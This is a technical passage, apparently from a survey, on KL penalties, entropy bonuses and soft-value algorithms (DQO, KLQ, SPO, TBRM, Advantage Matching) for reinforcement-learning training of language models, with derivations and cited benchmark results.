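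The standard correction is an importance weight, the ratio of the current policy's probability to the old policy's. At a fixed prefix $s$, with $w$ as the sampled token,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}[k_3]=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\omega\,k_3\big],\qquad \omega=\frac{\pi(w\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(w\mid s)}.$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO applies such weights to the reward term but not to the KL term. Their correction multiplies $k_3$ by $\omega$ and differentiates the product, which also corrects the direction of the gradient. The derivative of $\omega k_3$ is $\omega(\nabla k_3+k_3\nabla\log\pi)$, and its average is the token-level gradient of the reverse KL. This holds even when the current and sampling policies agree and $\omega$ equals 1, because the derivative of $\omega$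 does not vanish.

A token-level weight corrects for the choice of token but not for the prefix, which was also sampled from the old policy. Correcting for both requires multiplying the weights over the whole sequence. If each token became 1% more likely, the weight of a thousand-token response would be about 21,000. Shah and colleagues note that sequence-level weights are prone to high variance for this reason, and that none of their four placements is unbiased on old samples. They still found $k_1$ in the reward to be stable when they split each batch of 1,024 into updates of 256.

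Zhang and colleagues also derive losses for both directions of the KL, in a setting where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is both the source of samples and the reference. With $R$ as the reward and $\omega$ as the ratio of current to old probability for the whole sample, the losses to minimise are

$$-\omega R+\beta(\omega-\log\omega-1)\quad\text{for the forward KL},\qquad -\omega R+\beta(\omega\log\omega-\omega)\quad\text{for the reverse KL}.$$

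The forward penalty has the form of $k_3$. Zhang and colleagues show that $k_3$ corresponds to an unnormalised KL, which generalises the KL by adding the difference between the two distributions' total masses. This difference is zero for ordinary probability distributions. Zhang and colleagues periodically replace the reference with the current policy, so their penalty limits how fast the policy changes, much like the KL term in the PPO paper.

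Their full method also clips the weights, to between 0.8 and 1.28 for samples with a positive advantage, which reduces noise but adds some bias. They trained Qwen3-4B and compared it with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. The table shows accuracy on two years of AIME, a mathematics competition, at training step 400.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.5% | 33.5% |
| DAPO | 54.4% | 44.7% |
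| Zhang and colleagues, forward KL | 59.1% | 48.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues, reverse KL | 57.1% | 50.7% |

Neither direction is consistently better. The comparison also can't isolate the importance weight's contribution, since the new method differs from GRPO in its clipping, moving reference and selection of training prompts.

### Exact sums over the likeliest tokens

The sum over the vocabulary avoids the noise of a sampled token and the need to correct for how the old policy chose it. However, it uses a lot of memory, because it requires a probability from both models for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and modern vocabularies have 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, reduce the memory use by computing the sum exactly for the $k$ most likely tokens (here $k$ is a count, not an estimator) and sampling one token from the rest.

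For the reverse KL at one prefix, the estimate is

$$\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\pi(j)\log\frac{\pi(j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(j)}+m\log\frac{\pi(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)},$$

where $m$ is the total probability of the remaining tokens and $z$ is a token drawn from them in proportion to the policy's probabilities. The value is unbiased for every $k$, but the gradient again needs care. Differentiating $\pi(j)\log(\pi(j)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(j))$ produces the log-ratio times $\nabla\pi(j)$, plus $\nabla\pi(j)$ by itself. The extra pieces cancel over the full vocabulary, but not over the top $k$ alone. If the code handles the sampled token with the usual score-function gradient, the leftover pieces push probability from the likeliest tokens to the others. Zhang and Ba subtract a correction whose value is zero and whose gradient equals the leftover, which makes the gradient unbiased too.

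They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, trained to answer questions with a search engine, using a moving average of the policy's own weights as the reference. Average accuracy over seven question sets was 31.2% for GRPO and 34.8% with the moving reference and a sampled $k_3$ loss. An exact sum over 32 tokens plus one sampled token gave 36.4% for the reverse KL and 42.3% for the forward KL. When they added back the leftover push as a regulariser, the reverse KL reached 42.5%, while the forward KL barely changed. Much of the reverse KL's gain therefore came from spreading probability over more tokens, not from a more accurate estimate. Without the sampled token, the forward KL gave 42.2%, so the truncated sum was nearly as good at $k=32$.

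Zhang and Ba disagree with Shah and colleagues about where to put the penalty. They accept that adding the log-ratio to the reward gives the correct gradient for the sequence objective, but they argue against doing this for reasoning models because it penalizes every token in a long response for all later divergence, and because a reliable reward reduces the need for such a constraint. As evidence, they report 34.8% on the search task for their token-level version with a moving reference, against 10.6% for WARP, an earlier method that combines a moving reference with a sequence-level penalty. WARP is a separate algorithm, so other differences may have contributed to the gap.

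In the direct comparison on MATH, Shah and colleagues used a fixed reference and responses of at most 1,024 tokens. A sum of later log-ratios becomes noisier as responses get longer, and a token-level loss avoids that noise by ignoring part of the objective. Which works better may therefore depend on response length, but neither group varied the length while keeping the rest of the method the same.

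## The entropy bonus in practice: how it is computed and why a uniform bonus often fails

Unlike the KL penalty, an entropy bonus needs no second model. The policy already computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so the training code can calculate the token entropy at each sampled prefix exactly. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{policy}}-\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{t}H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)),$$

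where $\mathcal L_{\text{policy}}$ is the PPO or GRPO loss, the sum runs over every token position in the batch, and $N$ is the number of positions. This is a uniform bonus, because it gives every position the same weight and counts every token in the vocabulary. It costs little to compute. In two training set-ups that Shen (2025) timed in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, it lengthened each update by about 4% and 8%.

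### The gradient of token entropy

The bonus acts on the logits. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give the derivative of the entropy with respect to the logit $z_w$ of token $w$ as

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_w}=-\pi(w)\big[\log\pi(w)+H\big].$$

A token's surprisal is $-\log\pi(w)$, and entropy is the average surprisal. The bonus therefore raises the logits of tokens with above-average surprisal and lowers the rest. For the policy that outputs "yes" with probability 0.9, the derivative is −0.198 for "yes" and 0.198 for "no".

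The factor $\pi(w)$ makes the push on any single unlikely token tiny, but a modern vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, and only a few of them make sense after most prefixes. Suppose the model is certain of the next token and then moves 1% of the probability evenly onto the rest of the vocabulary. The entropy rises by 0.175 nats, as much as it would if the probabilities of two sensible tokens moved from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2. The bonus rises equally in both cases, although the first change inserts a nonsense token about once every hundred positions.

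### Randomness now and randomness later

The usual loss treats the sampled prefixes as fixed, so, like a token-level KL loss, it ignores a token's effect on later prefixes. The gradient of the sequence entropy, which Shen derives for softmax policies, includes that effect:

$$\nabla H(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\log\pi(y_u\mid s_u)\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

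Adding $-\alpha\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$ to each token's reward produces this gradient. The usual loss keeps only the $u=t$ term and averages it exactly over the vocabulary.

In the earlier two-token reference, the first token is "b" with probability 0.2, and the second token has an entropy of 0.693 nats after "b" and 0.325 after "a". The gradient of the sequence entropy with respect to the log-odds of "b" is 0.281. The first token's own entropy contributes 0.222 of this, and the greater uncertainty after "b" contributes the other 0.059, which the usual loss leaves out.

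Only an entropy bonus in the reward optimizes toward the maximum-entropy target distribution derived earlier, but it is noisier in long responses, for the same reason that a KL penalty in the reward is. Putting $\alpha\log\pi$ of the sampled token directly into the loss is a mistake because its average gradient is zero, as with a $k_1$ loss.

### Vocabulary size, length and the coefficient

With $\beta=0$, the earlier example of one correct 200-token string required an $\alpha$ below about 0.0005. Longer responses and larger vocabularies lower this limit. With a vocabulary of size $|V|=150{,}000$ and responses of length $T=1000$, of which exactly one earns a reward of 1, that response has half the probability when

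$$\frac1\alpha=T\log|V|=1000\times 11.918=11{,}918,\qquad \alpha\approx 8.4\times10^{-5}.$$

Above this value, the largest possible bonus, $\alpha T\log|V|$, exceeds the reward, so writing random tokens is the better strategy. The change is abrupt, and at $\alpha=10^{-4}$ the correct response has a probability of about $e^{-1918}$.

Even if ten tokens were acceptable at every position, giving $10^{1000}$ correct responses, the limit would rise only to $1.04\times10^{-4}$.

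The same quantity appears in a bound that Shen proves. If training stops at a point where the gradient of the regularised objective has norm $\varepsilon$, the expected reward for a prompt falls short of the best possible by at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\alpha C}+\alpha\big(T\log|V|-\log M\big),$$

where $M$ is the number of optimal responses and $C$ depends on the policy. The first term shows what the bonus can contribute, because without it the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. The second term is the bias that the bonus introduces, and it reaches 1, the whole reward, at the limit calculated above. In a simulated problem with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal and gave no gain when five or fewer were.

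Developers commonly use coefficients near 0.001, more than ten times the limit, and some of these runs work, partly because the usual loss treats prefixes as fixed. If each next-token distribution could adjust freely, it would settle at probabilities proportional to $\exp(Q/\alpha)$, where $Q$ is the ordinary expected reward after the token, excluding future entropy. Bad tokens would then together outweigh good ones at a position only if $\alpha\log|V|$, about 0.012 at $\alpha=0.001$, exceeded the drop in expected reward from choosing a bad token. This drop is almost the full reward on a problem that the policy nearly always solves, so the distribution stays sharp, but it is at most 0.005, below the threshold, on a problem that the policy solves once in two hundred attempts. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, which makes the drop larger on hard problems, but when every response in a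 group fails, all the advantages are zero and only the bonus affects those tokens. A breakdown can also reinforce itself, because noise lowers the success rate, and further bad tokens then reduce the expected reward by less.

### Longer text and a larger bonus

The token entropy is $\log|V|$ minus the KL divergence from $u$, the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Summed over a response, this gives

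$$\alpha H(\pi)=\alpha\log|V|\;\mathbb{E}[T]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,u\big)\Big].$$

A sequence-entropy bonus is thus a penalty for leaving the uniform token policy, plus $\alpha\log|V|$ for every token written. The penalty on a token is never larger than $\alpha\log|V|$, so an extra token never lowers the bonus. At $\alpha=0.001$ and a token entropy of 0.2 nats, a thousand more tokens add 0.2 to the bonus, a fifth of the reward of 1 for a correct answer. A KL penalty towards a language model does not reward length in this way, because an extra token never lowers the expected penalty.

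Under the full gradient, the token that ends the response gets less credit because it forgoes the entropy bonuses on later tokens. Under the usual loss, the bonus affects length indirectly, by making the model less certain about whether to stop. Shen observed slightly longer responses with entropy regularisation and suggests that a less certain model tends to keep writing. In a run with a constant coefficient, entropy and length surged together, and the extra text repeated earlier reasoning without improving the scores.

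Dividing the sequence entropy by the response's length stops the bonus from rewarding length itself. An extra token then increases the bonus only if its entropy is above the average of the tokens before it. For responses of a fixed length $T$, the effective coefficient becomes $\alpha/T$, and the limit in the example above becomes $1/\log|V|\approx 0.084$ at any length.

As with the KL penalty, this holds only if the code divides the bonus but not the policy term. Many implementations divide both by the number of tokens in the batch, so coefficients from different papers are hard to compare without the code.

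### Uniform bonuses in training

Yang and colleagues note in their survey that developers have obtained strong results both with and without an explicit bonus. One difficulty is that the useful range of coefficients is narrow and changes. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two coefficients. At 0.001, entropy still fell early in training, and average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 44.5%, compared with 44.2% without a bonus. At 0.005, entropy had exploded by step 40. The model's distribution for the first token of its answer to a competition problem was then almost uniform over the vocabulary, and the text that followed was largely meaningless.

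*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports the opposite result for the same two values in preliminary runs, where a coefficient of 0.005 prevented entropy collapse better than 0.001 and led to higher test scores. In later runs that started from a partly trained checkpoint, all four fixed coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.01 eventually made entropy rise sharply and ruined the model, and larger coefficients did so sooner.

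The effect of a uniform bonus also depends on how long responses are allowed to be. In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different response-length limits, both without a bonus and with a uniform bonus at coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01. On the MATH problems, the two smaller coefficients improved accuracy at a limit of 512 tokens. From 4,096 tokens upward, every coefficient reduced accuracy, although accuracy without the bonus kept rising with the limit. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the two smaller coefficients helped at 32 tokens but not at 512. The largest lowered accuracy by 30 percentage points at 32 tokens and by 64.1 at 512, where it fell from the baseline's 64.12% to nearly zero.

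Their explanation is that errors accumulate. If the bonus moves a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability onto invalid tokens at each step, and one such token spoils the solution, a chain of $T$ tokens stays valid with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With the 1% share from the earlier example, that is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Real models can sometimes recover from a bad token, so the formula overstates the damage. The experiment varied the length limit but did not measure $\varepsilon$, so its results fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

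The uniform bonus did little harm at 0.001, the coefficient they chose for their main comparison. It lowered MATH accuracy by 0.4 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model and raised it by 0.14 points on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Huang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues, and the Skywork developers all trained without a KL penalty, so only the reward counteracted the spread of probability into the tail in these runs.

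### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

Huang and colleagues compute the bonus over a trust region of plausible tokens instead of the whole vocabulary $V$. One version uses the two most likely tokens, and the other uses the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 99%. A softmax over only those tokens gives a local distribution. The bonus is this distribution's entropy multiplied by the ratio of $\log|V|$ to the logarithm of the set's size. The bonus does not reward moving probability to tokens outside the set. If the set contains one token, the bonus at that position is zero.

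| Accuracy (%) | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.04 | 64.12 | 73.52 | 72.38 |
| PPO with uniform bonus | 56.64 | 63.20 | 73.66 | 72.60 |
| Bonus over the two likeliest tokens | 58.26 | 66.28 | 74.29 | 74.76 |
| Bonus over 99% of the probability | 58.28 | 66.96 | 74.27 | 75.30 |

The gains over PPO range from 0.75 to 2.92 points. On a chat task, the 99% version also raised the reward model's score for both model sizes, while the uniform bonus slightly lowered it. Huang and colleagues treated that score as the true objective and did not consider reward exploitation.

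Expanding the set from two tokens to ten lowered accuracy on Countdown, and so did raising the threshold from 99% to 99.9%. The two-token version was also less stable on that task. Midway through training, the average probability of the most likely token dropped to about 0.67, perhaps because an entropy bonus over a fixed set of two tokens rewards uncertainty even where only one token is right.

The multiplier makes the restricted bonus hard to compare with the uniform one. It is about 17 for two tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, so at the same nominal coefficient the restricted bonus pushes the two tokens towards equal probability much harder. The restricted bonus may therefore do better partly because it is stronger where it applies. A uniform bonus of that strength would cause much more leakage, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the bonus's strength from the effect of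 where it is applied.

Shen uses a looser restriction that drops the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary. Removing a third of 150,000 tokens lowers $\log|V|$ only from 11.9 to 11.5, so the bound above gives little reason to expect a large effect. But the full method, which also adapts its coefficient, did better than the uniform bonus. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mean accuracy over six benchmarks was 45.0% for GRPO, 45.2% with a uniform bonus and 46.8% with Shen's method. On a distilled reasoning model of similar size, the figures were 61.6%, 62.5% and 64.4%.

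### Holding entropy at a set level

A coefficient that works well at one stage of training can be harmful at another, so several methods adjust it automatically. The Skywork developers set a target entropy of 0.2 nats and started with a coefficient of zero. After each step, they add 0.005 to a stored coefficient if the measured entropy is below the target and subtract 0.005 if it is above. The loss includes the bonus only while entropy is at or below the target, so the method does not keep entropy from rising above it. When they trained Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, entropy generally stayed above 0.2 and accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition kept improving.

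Shen instead keeps entropy within a band, 0.15 to 0.24 in one set-up, and limits the coefficient to between 0.0006 and 0.009 so that a sudden swing can't make it overshoot. *EntroPIC* (2025) uses proportional–integral control, which adjusts the coefficient in response to both the current error and the accumulated past error. The coefficient moves in the opposite direction to entropy.

With these rules, developers choose a target entropy, and $\alpha$ adjusts to keep the policy there. The target distribution then has no fixed temperature, because $\tau=\alpha+\beta$ changes during training. Direct evidence that these rules improve accuracy is limited. When Shen compared an adaptive coefficient with a constant one, test scores were similar, but the adaptive coefficient gave shorter responses and steadier entropy.

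Holding average entropy at a set level also doesn't control where the randomness occurs. An average of 0.2 nats per token could come from real choices between solution methods, or from slightly more than 1% of the probability leaking across the rest of the vocabulary at every position.

### High-entropy tokens

In reasoning text, entropy is concentrated at a few positions. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured entropy in Qwen2.5-7B's responses to mathematics problems and found that it was higher at words that direct an argument, such as "first", "because" and "however", than at other tokens. Average entropy was also higher in sentences where the model checked its work and, after reinforcement learning, in sentences unlike anything the original model wrote.

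Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, found that a minority of high-entropy tokens, which they call forking tokens, provides most of the learning signal. Their method applies the policy gradient only at the positions with the highest entropy (the top 20% in the version that Huang and colleagues tested) and adds no entropy bonus.

In that test, the restriction changed PPO's accuracy on MATH by about 0.1 points for both model sizes. On Countdown, it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 1.3 points and raised the larger model's by 0.56. When Jiang and colleagues also tried it, average accuracy fell from 44.2% to 43.3%, while majority-vote accuracy rose from 48.7% to 49.8%. Discarding most of the updates therefore had little effect on accuracy, which supports the finding about where the signal lies but does not show that the discarded updates are harmful.

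### Choosing the positions for a bonus

SIREN, a method from Jiang and colleagues, computes entropy over only the most likely tokens and keeps only the positions in each response where that entropy is highest. It then penalises the squared difference between the average entropy at those positions and its value at the start of training, so a rise in entropy is penalised as much as an equal fall.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN reached 54.6% by majority vote over several samples, against 49.2% for the uniform bonus. Per-sample accuracy was closer, at 46.1% and 44.5%. Much of the gain seems to come from the squared penalty, which reached 52.3% by majority vote without either restriction, though only 43.6% per sample. Without the penalty, the two restrictions failed to contain entropy even at a coefficient of 0.0001, and per-sample accuracy fell to 30.6%.

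Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAEC* that a hard cut-off may discard useful gradients at the excluded positions. Their position-aware entropy calibration instead gives each position a weight between 0 and 1. The weight depends on a score that combines the entropy among the most likely tokens, as a fraction of its maximum, with how close the top two tokens are in probability. A sigmoid centred on the 80th percentile of the response's scores converts each score into a weight, so uncertain positions count most but others still count a little.

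The code does not differentiate through the weights. If it did, the policy could increase the weighted average entropy by shifting weight to positions that were already random, without making any position more random. A second term penalises the policy only when the weighted entropy falls below a set fraction of its starting level.

The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, first by majority vote and then per sample.

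| Model | GRPO | Uniform bonus | PAEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 35.5% / 30.3% | 37.0% / 31.1% | 41.6% / 32.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.9% / 60.4% | 69.7% / 59.5% | 75.2% / 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.9% / 5.8% | 7.4% / 5.5% | 10.9% / 6.7% |

The uniform bonus helped only the smallest model, while PAEC had the best averages on all three. On the smallest, removing the position weights lowered the majority-vote figure to 38.3%, and removing the floor lowered it to 38.8%. An adaptive method that varies the coefficient with the problem's difficulty reached 38.7% by majority vote and 32.4% per sample, so PAEC's advantage per sample was only 0.3 points. The majority-vote averages are also uncertain because three of the five benchmarks are AIME competitions with 30 problems each, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points to that competition's score.

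### Entropy in the advantage

Cheng and colleagues use entropy to change the size of the reward-based updates instead of adding it to the objective. They replace the advantage $A_t$ with

$$A_t+\min\!\Big(\alpha H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{\kappa}\Big),$$

where $H_t$ is the token entropy, which the code treats as a constant, and $\kappa=2$. With GRPO they set $\alpha=0.4$. At a position with an entropy of 1 nat, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.4 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.6. Correct responses therefore reinforce uncertain choices more strongly, and wrong responses discourage them less. The cap prevents the extra term from reversing the sign of the advantage.

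The method does not use the gradient of $H_t$, so it does not directly push the policy towards randomness. As the policy concentrates probability on a rewarded choice, the entropy there falls and the extra term shrinks. At step 2,000, token entropy was 0.17 nats with the method and 0.34 with GRPO alone. Responses became longer and contained more checking and more words that direct an argument. In a run with a uniform bonus instead, entropy spiked after step 1,500.

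| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | Uniform bonus | Entropy in the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, one sample | 10.7% | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| AIME 2025, any of 256 samples | 50.0% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| AIME 2024, one sample | 11.9% | 16.0% | 12.6% |
| AIME 2024, any of 256 samples | 46.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |

The method improved on GRPO in all four rows, but the uniform bonus did better with a single sample on AIME 2024. The untrained model solved 66.7% of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 samples, more than any trained version. The gains also depend on the set-up. When Jiang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B with their own training recipe, it reached 43.5% accuracy per sample, compared with 44.5% for the uniform bonus and 44.2% for training with no entropy term.

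## Algorithms that learn soft values or match the target

PPO and GRPO average over text that the policy has just written, and their corrections for outdated samples work only while the policy has changed little. Another approach uses the formula for the optimal policy, which gives an exact equation for the log-ratio of policy to reference at every token of every response, whoever wrote it. An algorithm can take any text that has a reward and reduce the current policy's squared error in this equation. In principle, the text can come from earlier training runs, other models or people. The recent methods of this kind aim at the optimum for the KL penalty alone, without a separate entropy bonus. The section on diversity covers methods that change the target.

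### Errors at single tokens

At the optimum, each token's scaled log-ratio $\beta\log\rho_t$ equals the change in soft value that the token causes, with the reward as the final value. The error at one token, known as the Bellman residual, is

$$\delta_t=\beta\log\rho_t+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1}).$$

*Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data* (2021) applied soft Q-learning to text generation tasks with few good examples to imitate. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) introduced ETPO for language agents, whose actions can each span several tokens. ETPO splits the optimisation over actions into one over tokens, and the paper proves that the two are consistent. The method needs a numerical reward, which some text environments do not readily supply.

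*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the token residual to a fixed dataset. Its method, DQO, trains the language model and a separate value network that estimates $V(s)$. It needs no third network for Q-values, because the scaled log-ratio plus $V$ gives them. The dataset contains 20 responses to each problem, sampled from the starting model and marked right or wrong. Training requires no further sampling, but the value network takes up memory.

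The reward appears only in the last token's residual, so one-token residuals pass information back to earlier tokens slowly. DQO therefore replaces $V(s_{t+1})$ with a λ-return, a weighted mix of estimates that look one token ahead, two tokens ahead and so on. With $\lambda=1$, which worked best, the mix reduces to the actual reward minus the KL penalties on the remaining tokens. With $\lambda=0.95$, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of only 0.6%. On a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.95 reduced accuracy from 64.5% to 60.2% on GSM8K and from 24.9% to 22.6% on MATH.

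The same Gemma model reached 63.5% on GSM8K with DPO and 62.9% with Direct Reward Optimization (DRO), which applies similar losses to the whole response as a single action. On MATH, DQO beat DRO by only 0.3 points. On AIME 2024, with a Qwen2.5-Math-7B model that had first learned to write long solutions, DQO scored 25.3%, DRO 17.0%, and fine-tuning on only the correct samples 23.1%. Ji and colleagues did not run PPO or GRPO, so these results do not show how much accuracy, if any, DQO loses by never sampling during training.

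The value network can also indicate where a solution goes wrong. In one example from the training set, its estimate stayed between 0.60 and 0.80 for four segments and fell to 0.10 after the first false equation. Two segments later it had risen to 0.47, although the solution was still wrong.

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), from Brown and colleagues, also fits soft Q-values token by token, but on fresh samples from the current policy. Like DQO, it represents the Q-value as the scaled log-ratio plus $V$, which here comes from an extra output on the policy network. KLQ minimises the squared difference between the Q-value and a λ-return. It has no separate policy loss, because fitting the Q-value also updates the policy through the log-ratio.

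### KLQ as a version of PPO

Suppose that in each round KLQ moves the Q-values a fraction $c$ of the way towards the λ-return $G$. If the fit is exact, the new Q-value is $Q_k+c(G-Q_k)$, and the policy it implies is

$$\pi_{k+1}(w\mid s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(w\mid s)^{1-c}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(w\mid s)^{c}\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{c\,G(s,w)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The same policy maximises, at each prefix,

$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\pi}[A(s,w)]-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \eta=\beta\,\frac{1-c}{c},$$

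where $A=G-V$ is the estimated advantage. This is the objective of the PPO variant that uses a KL penalty instead of clipping, with one change: PPO puts the old policy first in the KL that limits the step, and here it comes second. A cautious update of the Q-values is therefore equivalent to a penalty for leaving the previous policy. At $c=0.5$, for example, $\eta$ equals $\beta$.

The equivalence holds when each round is solved exactly, whereas real training takes a few gradient steps per batch. All the experiments used $c=1$, which makes $\eta$ zero and removes the previous policy from the formula. In those runs, only the limited number of gradient steps kept the new policy near the old one.

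Brown and colleagues compared KLQ with PPO on summarisation and dialogue tasks, using a model with one billion parameters. The two methods reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences, and each update took about the same amount of computation. GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses at every KL coefficient tested, but the comparison used only 32 prompts per task and the confidence intervals were wide. The hyperparameters came from a PPO implementation, which may have put KLQ at a disadvantage. Early tests suggested that replacing part of the observed return with a value estimate helped, contrary to the DQO result. The experiments used different tasks and data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

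### Errors over a whole response

Adding the token residuals along a response cancels every intermediate value:

$$\delta(y)=\beta\log\rho(y)+V(x)-r(x,y),$$

where $\rho(y)$ is the probability ratio for the whole response. The condition that this sum is zero at the optimum is an example of path consistency. Earlier work in control trained separate policy and value networks and penalised violations on many stretches of a path. Applied to the whole response, the condition requires no intermediate values, only the starting value $V(x)$.

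Cohen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Policy Optimization*, show that nothing is lost by leaving out the shorter stretches. Their method, SPO, defines the Q-value after $t$ tokens as a running total,

$$\hat Q_t=\hat V(x)+\beta\sum_{u\le t}\log\rho_u.$$

These values satisfy the soft Bellman equation at every token before the last, whatever the model's weights. The equation requires $\rho_{t+1}$ to average one over the reference's next tokens, which always holds because $\sum_w\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)\,\pi(w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(w)=\sum_w\pi(w)=1$. The only possible error is therefore at the last token, between $\hat Q_T$ and the reward. If $\hat Q_T$ is right for every response, all the intermediate values are right and the policy is optimal.

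SPO has no value network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate each prompt's starting value before training by sampling 800 responses from the reference and counting the successes. They use rewards of 0 for success and −1 for failure, with $\beta\approx 0.087$, so a failure has 1/100,000 of the weight of a success in the estimate. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts. The true starting value is −0.66, but about two thirds of the time the 800 samples contain no success and the estimate is −1. Path consistency would then require every correct response to become 100,000 times as likely as under the reference, giving them a total probability of 50. No policy can satisfy that, so the errors on hard prompts never reach zero.

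Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on competitive programming problems with SPO and with PPO, using the same $\beta$. SPO's pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten programs passes all tests, rose throughout training, while PPO's declined somewhat. PPO was better with a single attempt, at 8.4% against 6.0% for SPO on its own samples. The target distribution does not explain SPO's low figure, because even on a problem that the reference model solves once in 2,000 attempts, the exact target would be correct 98% of the time. SPO also trained 85% faster, because it updated the weights on the sample-generating machines every ten batches, while PPO updated them after every batch.

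Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization (TBRM) obtains the starting value from the language model itself. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, treat the logits as soft Q-values, an idea they trace partly to the 2021 work on soft Q-learning for text. The constant that can be added to all the logits at a prefix without changing the policy is free to store a value. Their loss for one response is

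$$\Big(\log\sum_w e^{z_w(x)}+\log\rho(y)-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)^2,$$

where $z_w(x)$ is the logit of token $w$ at the start of the response. The first term plays the part of $V(x)/\beta$ and learns along with the policy. TBRM can therefore train on one response per prompt, with no value network, group of samples or clipping.

*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) applies TBRM to arithmetic and gives another reason for using the whole response. When the next state is random, an unbiased gradient of the squared token residual requires two independent samples of that state, a requirement the paper argues TBRM avoids. Ordinary text does not have this problem, because appending a given token always produces the same next state. For text, the advantage of using the whole response is that the final reward reaches every token in a single update.

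Yuan and colleagues report that on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TBRM averaged 1.3 points higher than GRPO across six mathematics benchmarks. Under comparable conditions, it also did better than PPO while using 22.5% less training time and 33% less GPU memory. When Do and colleagues ran the official code with the recommended settings, TBRM averaged 41.0%, compared with 40.2% for GRPO and 41.2% for Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes a length bias. TBRM training collapsed on every other base model they tried.

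### Matching the log-ratio to an advantage

The methods above use the optimal policy's starting value, which is unknown. Advantage Matching, from Do and colleagues, uses the soft advantage of the current policy instead, which is easier to estimate from samples. It minimises

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(\beta\log\rho-A_\pi\big)^2\Big],$$

where the code treats the soft advantage $A_\pi$ as a constant. As an earlier section noted, the two quantities agree everywhere only at the optimum. The proof shows that if they agree, the policy's own value function satisfies the soft Bellman equation, which has a single solution. Do and colleagues prove uniqueness by showing that each application of the equation shrinks the distance between two candidate value functions by at least the discount factor $\gamma$. That step requires $\gamma<1$, whereas training on text normally uses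 $\gamma=1$. For finite responses, working backwards from the last token, where the value is the reward, gives the same conclusion.

In the whole-response version, the policy writes $M$ responses to the same prompt. The advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the average regularised reward of the others:

$$A_\pi(y_i)\approx r_i-\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\big(r_j-\beta\log\rho(y_j)\big).$$

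Leaving out response $i$ keeps the estimate unbiased. On fresh samples, the loss's average gradient is the negative of the regularised objective's gradient, so Advantage Matching is equivalent, on average, to subtracting the $k_1$ penalty from the reward.

Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, reach almost the same loss from the normalising constant $Z(x)$. Trajectory balance comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probability proportional to a given score. Here the score is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and the loss is

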